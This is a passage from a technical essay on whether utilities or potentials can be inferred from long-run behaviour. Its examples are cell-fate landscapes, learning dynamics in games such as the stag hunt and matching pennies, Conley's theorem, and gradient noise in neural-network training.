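(They print the 5 and the 10 the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the predators would then die out.) The two populations could stay constant at R = 12 and C = 6.6, but any small disturbance grows until they rise and fall in a regular cycle, which is the attractor.

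The quasi-potential V must have the same value everywhere on the cycle. V never rises along the noiseless motion, and it can't fall either, because the motion keeps returning to its starting point. V therefore looks like a closed trough with a level floor. The walls show how strongly the system resists being pushed off the cycle, but the floor contains no information about which way the populations go round or how fast.

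Lin and colleagues give an example that makes this exact. Moved to the origin and written with h = x² + xy + y², their system has the quasi-potential V = ½(h − ½)², which is zero on the ellipse h = ½. Its drift is

f = −∇V + 2k(−∂h/∂y, ∂h/∂x),

with k = 1. The second term is at right angles to ∇V for any k, so we can change k without changing V. At k = 1 the system goes round the ellipse anticlockwise, at k = 10 it goes ten times as fast, and at k = −1 it goes clockwise. At k = 0 it doesn't go round at all, and every point on the ellipse is a resting state. If someone had built the system to circulate as fast as possible, a utility function based on V would miss the goal entirely.

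The speed can also vary along the ellipse. If k falls to 0.5 on one stretch and stays at 1 elsewhere, the system takes twice as long to cross that stretch, and a histogram would show it there more often. V is still the same at every point on the ellipse, because weakening the noise doesn't increase this difference in frequency. An observer who took the logarithm of the frequencies as utility would conclude that the system prefers the slow stretch, although it never stops there.

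## Cell types: ranking more than two attractors

Nolting and Abbott put the two plankton states on one scale by raising one quasi-potential until it matched the other at the saddle. This always works for two attractors with one saddle between them. Three attractors in a ring have three saddles but only two quasi-potentials to raise, so matching the heights at two saddles may leave a mismatch at the third. Biologists face this problem when they try to give every cell type in the body a height on one scale.

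The idea goes back to the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. *Theory of cell fate* quotes him as saying that the genes "correspond to the geological structure which moulds the form of the valley". In the mathematical version, a cell's state is the list of its genes' activity levels, and the drift comes from genes switching one another on and off. According to *Dynamical systems of fate and form in development*, Stuart Kauffman identified cell types with the attractors of such a gene network. On this view, a nerve cell and a liver cell can have the same genes and differ only in which attractor they are in.

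Only a gradient system has a landscape in the strict sense, and gene networks generally aren't gradient systems. *Rate-Independent Epigenetics* (2026) describes how the cell's energy supply sustains a persistent circulation in them.

### Four definitions of height

In *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012), Zhou, Aliyu and colleagues wanted a height U that would show which cell types tend to turn into which, and how hard it would be to reprogram one into another. They required U to be a Lyapunov function, to give the rates of noise-driven transitions, and to produce a transitive ranking, with no loops.

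Every definition they compared splits the drift f into a downhill slope and a remainder,

f = −∇U + g.

There are infinitely many ways to do this, and each definition picks one by putting a condition on g.

| Definition | Condition on the remainder | Lyapunov function? | Gives transition rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | g has no sources or sinks | Not in general | No |
| Jin Wang's landscape, −D ln p | g is the probability current divided by p | Only guaranteed as noise vanishes | Only guaranteed as noise vanishes |
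| Right-angle | g is at right angles to ∇U | Yes | Yes |
| Ping Ao's | g comes from an antisymmetric matrix acting on ∇U | Yes | Yes for equal noise in all directions |

The Helmholtz decomposition is the easiest to compute, because its condition gives a standard equation for U alone. But g can point partly uphill, so U can rise even without noise.

Wang defines the landscape as −D ln p, where p is the stationary density and D is the noise strength. Coomer, Ham and Stumpf (2022) call this "by far the most commonly employed approach" in *Noise distorts the epigenetic landscape and shapes cell-fate decisions*, and *Learning the Energy Landscapes of Dynamical Systems via Energetic Variational Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses it for a pair of interacting genes. In Wang's full theory, the landscape and the current together drive the cell. As with the plankton, −D ln p is guaranteed to match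 the quasi-potential only when the noise is so weak that transitions are too rare to observe.

The right-angle condition is the one the quasi-potential satisfies, so within a basin U equals the least noise-driven effort needed to climb. Ao's definition is closely related. It writes the drift as

f = −(N + Q)∇U,

where the symmetric matrix N gives the relative strength of the noise in each direction and Q is antisymmetric. Q contributes nothing to the rate at which U changes, so U never rises. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, N is the identity matrix and Ao's condition is the right-angle condition.

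For unequal noise, Zhou and colleagues concluded that Ao's U could not give transition rates, because f + ∇U is no longer at right angles to the slope. Zhou and Li's *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* (2018) supports the opposite conclusion. The part of f that noise has to reverse is N∇U, not ∇U, and the remainder, f + N∇U, is at right angles to the slope. Ao's U therefore satisfies the same equation as the quasi-potential for that noise, and the two coincide at least when there is a single resting attractor. Knowing f, N and U does not fully determine Q. In a system with ten variables, 36 of Q's 45 free entries remain undetermined.

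### The spiral and the four valleys

Zhou and colleagues' first example has one attractor, at the origin:

dx/dt = −x + y²
dy/dt = −y − xy.

The right-angle split gives U = (x² + y²)/2, with the remainder (y², −xy). Their Helmholtz split gives U = (x² + y² + xy²)/2. At the point (−2, 3), the Helmholtz U is −2.5, which is lower than its value of 0 at the attractor, although the noiseless system runs from that point to the attractor. At the mirror-image point (2, 3), the Helmholtz U is 15.5. The right-angle U is 6.5 at both points.

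They compared the definitions at nine points with a separate numerical calculation of the least action, and only the right-angle U agreed. For Wang's landscape, the computed density at D = 0.015 did not reach the high ground on either side. At the stronger noise levels where it did, the landscape was lopsided. The lopsidedness is a real property of p. The remainder bunches the flow together where x is positive and spreads it out where x is negative, which changes the density without changing the least action needed to reach a point.

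The second example has four attractors, one towards each corner of a square, and the right-angle potential

U = ½(x⁴ + y⁴) − 5(x² + y²) + xy + x.

The heights of the attractors work out to about −32.6, −27.9, −22.4 and −18.2. Zhou and colleagues again found that U matched the least action, while the barriers in Wang's landscape mostly did not, even at D = 20. They reported little improvement in numerical tests with other settings.

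The second mismatch must have come from the numerical solution, not from Wang's definition. The remainder here is the slope rotated by 90 degrees, and such a flow has no sources or sinks. As in the stirred bowl, the circulation therefore leaves the stationary density proportional to exp(−U/D) at every noise strength, so −D ln p equals U apart from a constant. The same U also meets the Helmholtz condition, although Zhou and colleagues left that method out of the test. Only the spiral example, then, distinguishes the definitions. The four-attractor example shows how hard p can be to compute accurately, even with two variables and known equations.

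### When the comparisons form a loop

Any single function U ranks its attractors consistently, because it assigns each one a number. The third requirement therefore adds something only if the ranking must also agree with the easier direction of movement between each pair. Zhou and colleagues saw no guarantee that it would. The right-angle U measures the effort of leaving one attractor, from its bottom to a saddle, and has no simple relation to the effort of moving through several basins. They expected consistency to fail in systems such as the cell cycle and daily rhythms. They conjectured that it holds for the networks that control development, which runs in one direction, but their four-attractor example is little evidence for this because it was constructed to have a single smooth U.

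Pairwise comparisons don't always give a consistent ranking. In an example of our own, three attractors lie on a ring with a ridge between each pair. The barrier is 2 units from 1 to 2, 2 units from 2 to 3, and 3 units from 3 to 1. Every reverse barrier is 5 units. It is easier to go from 1 to 2 than back, so 2 ranks above 1. In the same way, 3 ranks above 2, and 1 ranks above 3. The differences between the barriers put 2 three units below 1, 3 three units below 2, and 1 two units below 3. Going once round the ring would therefore mean descending 8 units and ending back at the start, which is the sort of loop that a money pump exploits.

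Freidlin and Wentzell's theory nevertheless assigns each attractor one height. Yan explains the construction, which uses diagrams called W-graphs. For weak noise, the theory treats the system as a chain that jumps from one attractor to another at a rate of roughly exp(−action/D). A W-graph for attractor 3 is a tree rooted at 3, with one arrow out of each of the other attractors, so that following the arrows always leads to 3. The height of attractor 3 is the smallest total action of the arrows in any such tree.

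The method rests on an exact theorem about Markov chains. Each tree has a weight equal to the product of the rates on its arrows, and w(i) is the sum of the weights of all trees with root i. The long-run share of i is proportional to w(i). Adding an arrow from i to another state turns a tree with root i into a diagram in which every state has one outgoing arrow and the only loop passes through i. Adding an arrow from j to i to a tree with root j, for every other state j, produces the same collection of diagrams. With shares proportional to w, the total flow out of i therefore equals the total flow in, which is the condition for a stationary distribution. Under weak noise, the tree with root i that has the smallest total action W outweighs the others, so the share of i is roughly proportional to exp(−W/D).

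| Attractor | Cheapest tree | Total cost W | Share at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2→3, 3→1 | 5 | 11% |
| 2 | 3→1, 1→2 | 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 1→2, 2→3 | 4 | 79% |

State 3 therefore ranks first, although state 1 ranks above it when only the two are compared. The direct move from 1 to 3 has a cost of 5, while the route through 2 has a cost of 4. Yan notes that using the lower indirect costs never changes the totals of the minimum-cost trees, and here moving from 3 to 1 is still easier than the reverse. The waiting times explain the ranking. The system nearly always cycles through 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and a visit to 1 or 2 lasts about e⁴, or 55 time units, while a visit to 3 lasts about e⁶, or 403.

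State 3 is also the hardest to leave, but in general this doesn't guarantee that the system spends the most time there. In Yan's example of three attractors on a circle, the system doesn't spend the most time in the attractor with the highest escape barrier, because that attractor is hard to reach from the other two.

The trees give a global ranking for any set of costs, cyclic or not, so the existence of a ranking is no evidence that the pairwise tendencies agree with it. This ranking also predicts badly when a state becomes unavailable. With all three states open, the system spends about seven times as long in 3 as in 1. If state 2 is closed off, so that the system can move only between 1 and 3, it spends about 55 times as long in 1 as in 3. Removing a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two for a subject who follows Luce's rule or for a chain in detailed balance. On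 this ring, however, a utility function fitted to the three shares would get the order of 1 and 3 wrong without state 2.

The global heights also give some wrong barriers. If state 3 has height 0, the other two have height 1. The height of any other point is the smallest sum of an attractor's height and the climb from that attractor to the point, which puts all three ridges at 3. The barrier from 2 back to 1 then appears to be 2, when it is actually 5. The forward barriers are correct, but an observer with only the finished landscape couldn't tell which barriers are correct and which are not.

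Even a consistent ranking of attractors isn't enough to predict which one a stem cell will enter next. Zhou and colleagues describe a cell in valley A, with valley B behind a low ridge and a deeper valley C behind a high one. Under moderate noise the cell goes to B first, and the preference for C shows only after a long time or under stronger noise.

### Noise and cell counts

Noise inside a cell comes partly from the small numbers of molecules, so its strength usually varies with the cell's state. Coomer and colleagues used simple models to show that such noise can change the qualitative features of the landscape, and that it limits what researchers can learn about gene regulation from single-cell data. The University of Melbourne's *A new study explores the role of noise in shaping cell decisions* describes noise filling in valleys, moving them and changing the number of cell types.

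A small example of our own shows how a valley can appear without an attractor. Let x be a quantity between −1 and 1 with drift −x, so that 0 is the only attractor. Under even noise the histogram peaks at 0. If the noise strength is instead 1 − x², strongest in the middle, the formula from Landauer's blowtorch gives

p(x) ∝ 1/√(1 − x²).

This density is lowest at 0 and highest at the two ends. Using −ln p as the landscape would therefore give two cell types, one at each end, and a ridge at 0, the only state where a cell would rest under the drift alone. A follow-up study, *Molecular noise modulates transitions in the cell-fate differentiation landscape*, found that noise also produces routes between valleys that differ substantially from the least-action paths.

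Real data add another difficulty, because the number of cells of each type in a sample depends on how fast each type multiplies as well as how often cells switch types. *Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape* (2026) shows that a snapshot approaches the stationary density of the switching alone when the population has stopped growing and competition affects all types equally. Otherwise, a type may be common simply because its cells divide quickly. *Dynamical systems of fate and form in development* points out that signals that change over time also undermine the steady-state assumption.

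Zhou and Li argue that the global quasi-potential suits biology better than the one measured from a single attractor, because a cell's noise has a fixed strength while an observer can wait longer. Their argument requires the observer to wait long enough for cells to switch attractors many times. Over shorter times, each cell stays in the attractor where development left it, and the proportions of cell types reflect the cells' history more than the attractors' quasi-potential values.

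### Landscapes that leave the valleys unranked

Some biologists have kept Waddington's landscape while giving up the attempt to compare its valleys. Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, consider systems that have finitely many resting states, no cycles or chaos, and a layout of paths that survives small changes to the drift. Results by the mathematician Stephen Smale imply that such a system has a Lyapunov function V. Apart from small adjustments at the resting states, its drift can take the form

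f = −G∇V.

Here G is a symmetric matrix that can vary from state to state and always keeps the motion downhill. It comes from a metric, a rule for measuring distance that determines which downhill direction counts as steepest. Rand and colleagues conclude that Waddington's metaphor is literally true for these systems.

V contains less information than the metaphor suggests because, as with the ball on the track, a Lyapunov function does not determine the relative depths of the valleys. Rand and colleagues therefore put all the attractors on the bottom level of their ordering, with the saddles above them.

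V also does not determine where a cell goes after leaving a valley. A slight change in the drift can send the path from a saddle to a different attractor, which is called a heteroclinic flip. V and the metric together determine the destination. In *A geometrical perspective on development*, Raju and Siggia (2023) illustrate the metric's role with two flows that share the potential y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/4 and all their resting states but take very different paths between those states.

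Models of this kind have made successful predictions without ranking cell types. Raju and Siggia review one for the worm *C. elegans*, in which precursor cells choose among three fates under the influence of a nearby anchor cell. If experimenters destroy the anchor cell early, every precursor takes the default fate. If they destroy it at intermediate times, the other two fates appear in equal proportions. If the three fates lay in a line, those proportions should have varied with the timing, so the result was evidence of which valleys connect. The resulting model fitted the known effects of changing the signals and predicted the outcomes of new, timed changes.

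*Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* joins two landscapes to describe mouse stem cells passing through five cell types. Raju and Siggia report that the model correctly predicted the effects of new combinations of signals. These predictions concern how signals open and close routes, which depends on the saddles and the metric as well as the valleys. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* cautions that researchers have analysed relatively few systems this way.

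Machine-learning models have begun to include the circulation explicitly. *Chreode* (2026) predicts a cell's next state by adding the downhill slope of a potential, a rotation from an antisymmetric matrix and a random spread, all learned from data. Reading the potential alone as what the cell "prefers" would discard the rotation, which the predictions also depend on.

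## Players learning in games: shared potentials and endless cycles

In game theory, the utilities are known from the start, so we can check a recovered function against them. We can't do this for a cell, because nobody knows what its utilities are, if it has any. Game theorists write down what each player gains from every combination of actions, add a rule for how the players adjust, and work out how play develops. We can then take the logarithm of each combination's long-run frequency and compare it with the original utilities.

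### Games with a shared potential

Call a choice of one action by every player an outcome, and let u_i(a) be player i's payoff at outcome a. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as one with a single function Φ that tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one player changes action and the others do not, moving play from a to b, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

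Φ(b) − Φ(a) = u_i(b) − u_i(a).

Players tend to move towards higher Φ, so Φ corresponds to −V in the lake. The players don't need to know Φ or share goals.

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, gave a rule for how players adjust their actions, which game theorists call log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(u_i/T), while the others repeat their last actions. Here u_i is the player's utility from that action, given what the others are playing, and T is the strength of the noise. With two actions, this is Luce's rule from the choice chains.

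In a potential game we can put Φ in place of u_i, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on player i's own action, and that amount cancels from the probabilities. The argument from the choice chains then carries over. Suppose that the share of time at each outcome is proportional to exp(Φ/T), and that a and b differ only in player i's action. The frequency of moves from a to b is then proportional to exp(Φ(a)/T) · exp(Φ(b)/T)/z_i, where z_i is the sum of exp(Φ/T) over player i's actions and is the same at a and at b. Moves back are equally frequent, so the stationary distribution is

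p(a) ∝ exp(Φ(a)/T).

*Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that this is the same Markov chain as Glauber dynamics, which physicists use to model magnets.

### A stag hunt that ends in hares

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

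| Outcome | Hunter 1's payoff | Hunter 2's payoff | Sum | Potential Φ | Share of time at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Only hunter 1 hunts stag | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| Only hunter 2 hunts stag | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 81% |

The hunters spend 81% of their time hunting hares, although both would rather hunt stag together. The logarithms of the time shares recover the potential Φ correctly, but Φ is neither hunter's utility nor the sum of the two. It ranks the two main outcomes in the opposite order to both hunters' preferences.

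Each hunter's payoff equals Φ, plus 3 if the other hunts stag. Those 3 units are the missing piece, and they cancel from every decision because neither hunter controls what the other does. If we cut them to 2, both hunters become indifferent between the two main outcomes. If we remove them, both prefer the outcome where they hunt hares. The histogram and the probability of every move are the same in all three cases, so a film of the hunt would not help the observer as the film of the stirred bowl did. The observer would have to offer the hunters a different kind of choice, for example by asking how much payoff they would give up to make the other hunt stag.

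Some papers blur this distinction. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls the outcome with the highest potential "efficient". That is fair if every player's payoff equals the potential, but in the stag hunt the term would apply to both players hunting hare, even though both would get more by hunting stag together.

### Which outcome survives as mistakes become rare

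An outcome is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share of time does not vanish as the noise goes to zero. According to *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018), only the outcomes with the highest potential are stochastically stable under log-linear learning in a potential game. In the stag hunt, that outcome is both players hunting hare.

Both-hare is also the *risk-dominant* outcome, meaning that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare does better with hare, which has an average payoff of 3 compared with 2 for stag. In symmetric games of this kind, the equilibrium with the highest potential is always the risk-dominant one, because each equilibrium's potential, measured from the mismatched outcomes, equals what a player would lose by being the only one to leave it. A hunter loses 3 by leaving both-hare and 1 by leaving both-stag.

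Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, arrived at risk dominance in 1993 using a different kind of model. In their models, players give the best reply except for rare mistakes, which are equally likely however much payoff they lose. Suppose each of 100 hunters does best by hunting stag only if at least about three quarters of the others do. It takes about 75 simultaneous mistakes to move everyone from hare to stag and only about 25 to move them back, so in the long run they mostly hunt hare. The number of mistakes needed to switch plays the same role here as the quasi-potential did for plankton.

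The population may take a very long time to reach the long-run outcome. If each hunter errs once in a hundred rounds, the chance that exactly 25 of the 100 err in the same round is about 10⁻²⁷, so a population that starts with stag will in practice stay there. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied players who each interact only with a few neighbours. In symmetric two-action games, revising their actions in random order was enough to bring them to the risk-dominant action.

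The form of the mistakes also matters. With only two hunters who revise one at a time, a single mistake can start a move out of either equilibrium. If all mistakes are equally likely, both-stag and both-hare get equal shares, whatever the error rate. An observer who assumed log-linear learning would conclude that the two outcomes had the same potential, when the potentials are 1 and 3.

### Matching pennies never settles

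Matching pennies has no potential. Each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whoever has just lost wants to switch, so play tends to run from heads-heads to heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads and back to the start. Each of these four switches gains the switcher 2, so the gains around the loop add up to 8, whereas changes in a potential would add up to zero.

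Under log-linear learning, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, whatever the stakes. As with the three-option cycle, the histogram is the same as it would be if the players were indifferent to the outcome. But at T = 1, a player whose turn it is switches 88% of the time when losing and only 12% of the time when winning.

The equilibrium is equally uninformative. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins. If we change the game so that both players want to match, tossing is still an equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot tell from mixed equilibria like this one whether the players' interests are aligned or opposed.

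To see the motion without noise, let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Under the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of both evolution and learning, the probability of an action grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. Here that gives

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along any path, so play follows a closed loop for ever from any starting point strictly inside the square of possible mixtures, other than its centre. In the long run, each player still shows heads half the time on average, which is why textbooks often say that learning "converges" in such games. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, compare this to saying that the moon converges to the earth, since play circles the centre without settling there.

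Even these averages are a poor guide to what a player wants. Suppose player 1 now wins 3 from player 2 when both show heads, with the other payments unchanged. The time averages again match the equilibrium, in which each player shows heads a third of the time. Tripling player 1's prize for matched heads has made player 1 show heads less often. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's frequencies leave the *opponent* indifferent between heads and tails, so player 1's frequencies depend on player 2's payoffs.

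The loops also depend on the absence of noise. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that even slight noise makes a broad family of learning rules, including the replicator, drift on average towards the edges of the space, where players' choices are nearly certain.

### Conley's theorem

In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley proved that something like a potential exists for every flow, including this one. The theorem depends on a broad definition of returning to a starting point.

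A *chain* from state x to state y follows the flow for at least a time τ, makes a jump shorter than ε, follows the flow again for at least τ, and so on, with the last jump ending at y. A state is *chain recurrent* if there is a chain from it back to itself for every τ and every positive ε. Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain this with a demon who controls the tiny rounding errors in a computer simulation. A starting point is chain recurrent if the demon can always make the simulation return to it, however precise the computer is. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same *component* if there are chains between them in both directions for every τ and every positive ε.

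Conley's theorem states that every flow on a compact metric space has a *complete Lyapunov function*, a continuous function γ with these properties:

- γ strictly decreases along the motion from every state that is not chain recurrent.
- Two chain recurrent states have the same value of γ if and only if they belong to the same component.
- The values that γ takes on the chain recurrent states are nowhere dense, so every interval of numbers contains a smaller interval with none of them.

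Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that every game is a potential game if we take components instead of equilibria as its outcomes. This is true, but how much we can learn from γ depends on the size of the components. In matching pennies, every loop returns to its start without a jump, and a small jump leads from one loop to the next, so a chain can spiral outwards or inwards from any state to any other. The whole square is therefore a single component, and γ has the same value everywhere, including at the equilibrium and at heads-heads. It would also be constant if the players went round the other way.

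The same holds for two-player rock-paper-scissors and for every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* shows that every outcome is also chain recurrent if players can get from any outcome to any other through switches that each benefit the player who makes them.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that in potential games, the chain recurrent states of the replicator dynamics are exactly the resting states. Having an ordinary Lyapunov function does not guarantee this. In Conley's counterexample, every point on the edge of a square is at rest and every point inside flows straight down. Height is therefore a Lyapunov function, but tiny jumps along the edge lead from the bottom back to the top, so the whole square is chain recurrent.

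The stag hunt has five components under the replicator dynamics: the four outcomes in the table and the mixed equilibrium in which each hunter hunts stag three quarters of the time. The function γ must be lower at both-stag and both-hare than at the mixed equilibrium. It may be lower at both-stag than at both-hare or the reverse, as with the two holes on the track.

### Splitting a game into parts

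Most games are part potential game and part cycle. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed that every finite game can be written as a sum of three parts in exactly one way. They draw a graph with one node for each outcome and an edge between any two outcomes that differ in a single player's action. Each edge carries a flow equal to what that player gains by switching. The *potential* part is the flow that comes from differences in a single function Φ, chosen to fit the whole flow as closely as possible. The rest of the flow is the *harmonic* part, which circulates, with as much flowing into each node as out of it. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are purely harmonic. The third part, which they call *nonstrategic*, consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do, such as the hunters' 3 units, so it adds nothing to the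 flow on any edge.

Suppose that matching coins is worth 6 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. The potential part of this game makes a match worth 4 to each player, and the harmonic part adds 2 for player 1 and subtracts 2 for player 2. Under log-linear learning at T = 1, the potential part alone would make each matched outcome e⁴, or about 55, times as common as each mismatched one. In the full game, the ratio is about 15. Its logarithm, 2.7, equals neither player's gain from a match nor the potential part's value of 4.

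The record of individual moves does better. For any game, the rule for log-linear learning gives

ln[P(a → b)/P(b → a)] = (u_i(b) − u_i(a))/T,

where player i is the one who switches. An observer who knows T can therefore read off the flow on every edge and compute both the potential and the harmonic parts from it. The histogram gives the potential part only if the harmonic part is zero, and no amount of watching gives the nonstrategic part.

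That last part accounts for half of the independent payoff numbers in any game with two actions per player, according to Candogan and colleagues' formulas.

| Game | Potential | Harmonic | Nonstrategic | All payoff numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 players, 3 actions each | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 players, 2 actions each | 1,023 | 4,097 | 5,120 | 10,240 |

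The table also suggests that potential games are special, especially when there are many players. Blume and Durlauf similarly warn in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* that Gibbs equilibria, which come from the same statistical physics, typically don't exist unless the people in the model are very alike.

A small harmonic part may change a game's long-run behavior only slightly. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) proves that at a fixed noise level, the stationary distribution approaches that of a potential game as the game approaches that potential game. With less noise, the distribution is more sensitive to the difference between the two games. At the other extreme, *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) shows that in every harmonic game, a large family of noiseless learning rules keeps returning close to almost every starting point.

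### Taking recurrence as the outcome

Papadimitriou and Piliouras argue that game theorists should predict the outcome of a game with chain recurrent sets instead of Nash equilibria. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, strengthened this case by proving that in one game with two players and three actions each, no continuous, deterministic, memoryless learning rule can have the Nash equilibria as its only chain recurrent states. The equilibria in this game form a ring, and such a rule would have to draw the whole strategy space onto it, which is topologically impossible. If a game has only isolated equilibria, a suitable rule exists, but the one they give requires computing an equilibrium first and then moves straight toward it.

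Chain recurrent sets can be hard to find, so much of the recent work uses *sink equilibria*, which are simpler. An arrow on each edge of the graph points to the outcome that the switching player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of outcomes in which following the arrows can lead from any outcome to any other, but never out of the group. This definition uses only ordinal preferences. Every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, and for some years researchers hoped that attractors and sink equilibria would match one to one.

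The attractors of the replicator dynamics do not always correspond one-to-one with a game's sink equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, constructed counterexamples in which two players at some outcome each gain by switching alone. If they move one at a time, they stay inside the sink equilibrium. If both shift gradually at once, as the replicator dynamics allow, play passes through mixtures that include an outcome outside it.

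In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) worked out more exactly what ordinal preferences can predict about play. If a set of strategies is stable, no player at any of its pure outcomes strictly gains by switching to an outcome outside it. The converse holds when the set consists of everything the players can do when each is restricted to certain actions, but not in general. In one game with three players and two actions each, nobody at any of seven outcomes wants to move to the eighth. But while the first two players are mixing their actions, the third gains on average by a switch that brings in the eighth outcome, and play drifts away from the seven. Whether that switch benefits the third player depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Abbadi and colleagues also show four games that have identical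 arrows and differ in a single payoff, but whose players end up in different places. They note that this matters for training AI systems from preferences, since the designer has to turn an ordering into numerical rewards.

The attractors and the players' preferences therefore partly constrain each other, but neither determines the other. Predicting how often play reaches each attractor also requires a distribution of starting strategies. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe the meaning of a game as a function that turns this distribution into a distribution of outcomes, and *Swim till You Sink* (2024) computes such outcome distributions, or basin shares, over sink equilibria. In the stag hunt, where x and y are now the players' probabilities of hunting stag, the downward-sloping branch of x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y) between the mismatched corners separates the two basins. If all pairs of starting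 probabilities are equally likely, play reaches both-hare 84% of the time and both-stag 16% of the time.

The theory is now fairly complete for attractors that are cycles. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved that a cycle of outcomes is stable under the replicator dynamics exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, in which players move towards their best reply to the current mixture. They also gave an efficient test for stability and showed that a sink equilibrium that is a single cycle is always an attractor, so the arrows alone are enough to identify it as one.

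The oldest example is a game that Shapley published in 1964. One version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a tie −1 to each player. The six outcomes without a tie form a cycle that attracts play. The players' combined payoff is close to 1 on this cycle, but averages 0 at the Nash equilibrium, where both choose each move with equal probability. A histogram of outcomes would correctly suggest that both players dislike ties, but would be less help in inferring their preferences among the six outcomes on the cycle. Without noise, each stay near one of these outcomes lasts longer than the one before, so the share of time spent near each never settles on a long-run value.

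## Neural networks: loss during training and energy in stored patterns

A neural network involves two dynamical systems that are easy to confuse. The first is training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on a set of examples. The weights are numbers, often millions or billions of them, that set how strongly the artificial neurons affect one another, and a state of this system is a complete list of them. The second system is the trained network in use, when the weights stay fixed and the activity of the neurons changes. Its state is a pattern of activity. Both systems can have attractors and something like a potential, but the potential is a function of the weights in the first system and of the activity in the second.

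### Gradient descent as drift plus noise

Most training programs use stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. At each step the program calculates the slope of the loss on a random batch of S examples and moves the weights θ a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ − η∇L_batch(θ),

where η is the learning rate. The slope on the batch equals the slope of L, the loss on all the examples, plus a random error with mean zero. The covariance of this error is C(θ)/S, where C describes how much the slope varies between examples, and in which directions. If each step counts as η units of time, the weights have drift −∇L and noise with variance ηC/S per unit of time. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe this as an approximation for small learning rates. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the noise as halving the batch.

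The drift comes entirely from the slope of the loss, as in the lake example. If C were also the same in every direction and for all weights, the stationary distribution would have the Boltzmann form, and an observer could recover the loss from the distribution's logarithm. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives this condition.

Real gradient noise is uneven. Take a network with only two weights, x and y, whose loss is a round bowl, L = (x² + y²)/2. Let the noise have a variance of 0.08 per unit of time in x and 0.02 in y. In this bowl the long-run variance of each weight is half its noise variance, so it is 0.04 for x and 0.01 for y, and the stationary density is

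p(x, y) ∝ exp(−12.5x² − 50y²).

The contours of the loss are circles, but those of p are ovals twice as long as they are wide. The weights (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have the same loss, yet the density p is about 4.5 times as high at the first. An observer who took ln p as the utility function would therefore assign the first a higher utility.

Uneven noise can also hide a real difference in loss. Suppose L = (4x² + y²)/2 and the noise is the same as before. The loss now rises four times as steeply in x, but the noise variance is four times as large in that direction, so both weights have a long-run variance of 0.01. The stationary distribution is round even though the loss is not. This case may be closer to practice than the first example. Huang and Deng report that gradient noise in many large networks is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, though they add that the approximation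 behind this result can be poor.

### Weights that circulate

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) described training at a constant learning rate as moving towards the best weights and then bouncing around them. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argued for a different account of the later stage. They defined an effective potential Φ = −(η/2S) ln p and proved that it equals the loss, apart from a constant, only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and for all weights. Otherwise the most likely weights need not be at a minimum of the loss. They also split the drift as Ping Ao did to define a cell's height, and concluded that the rest of the drift carries the weights round closed loops.

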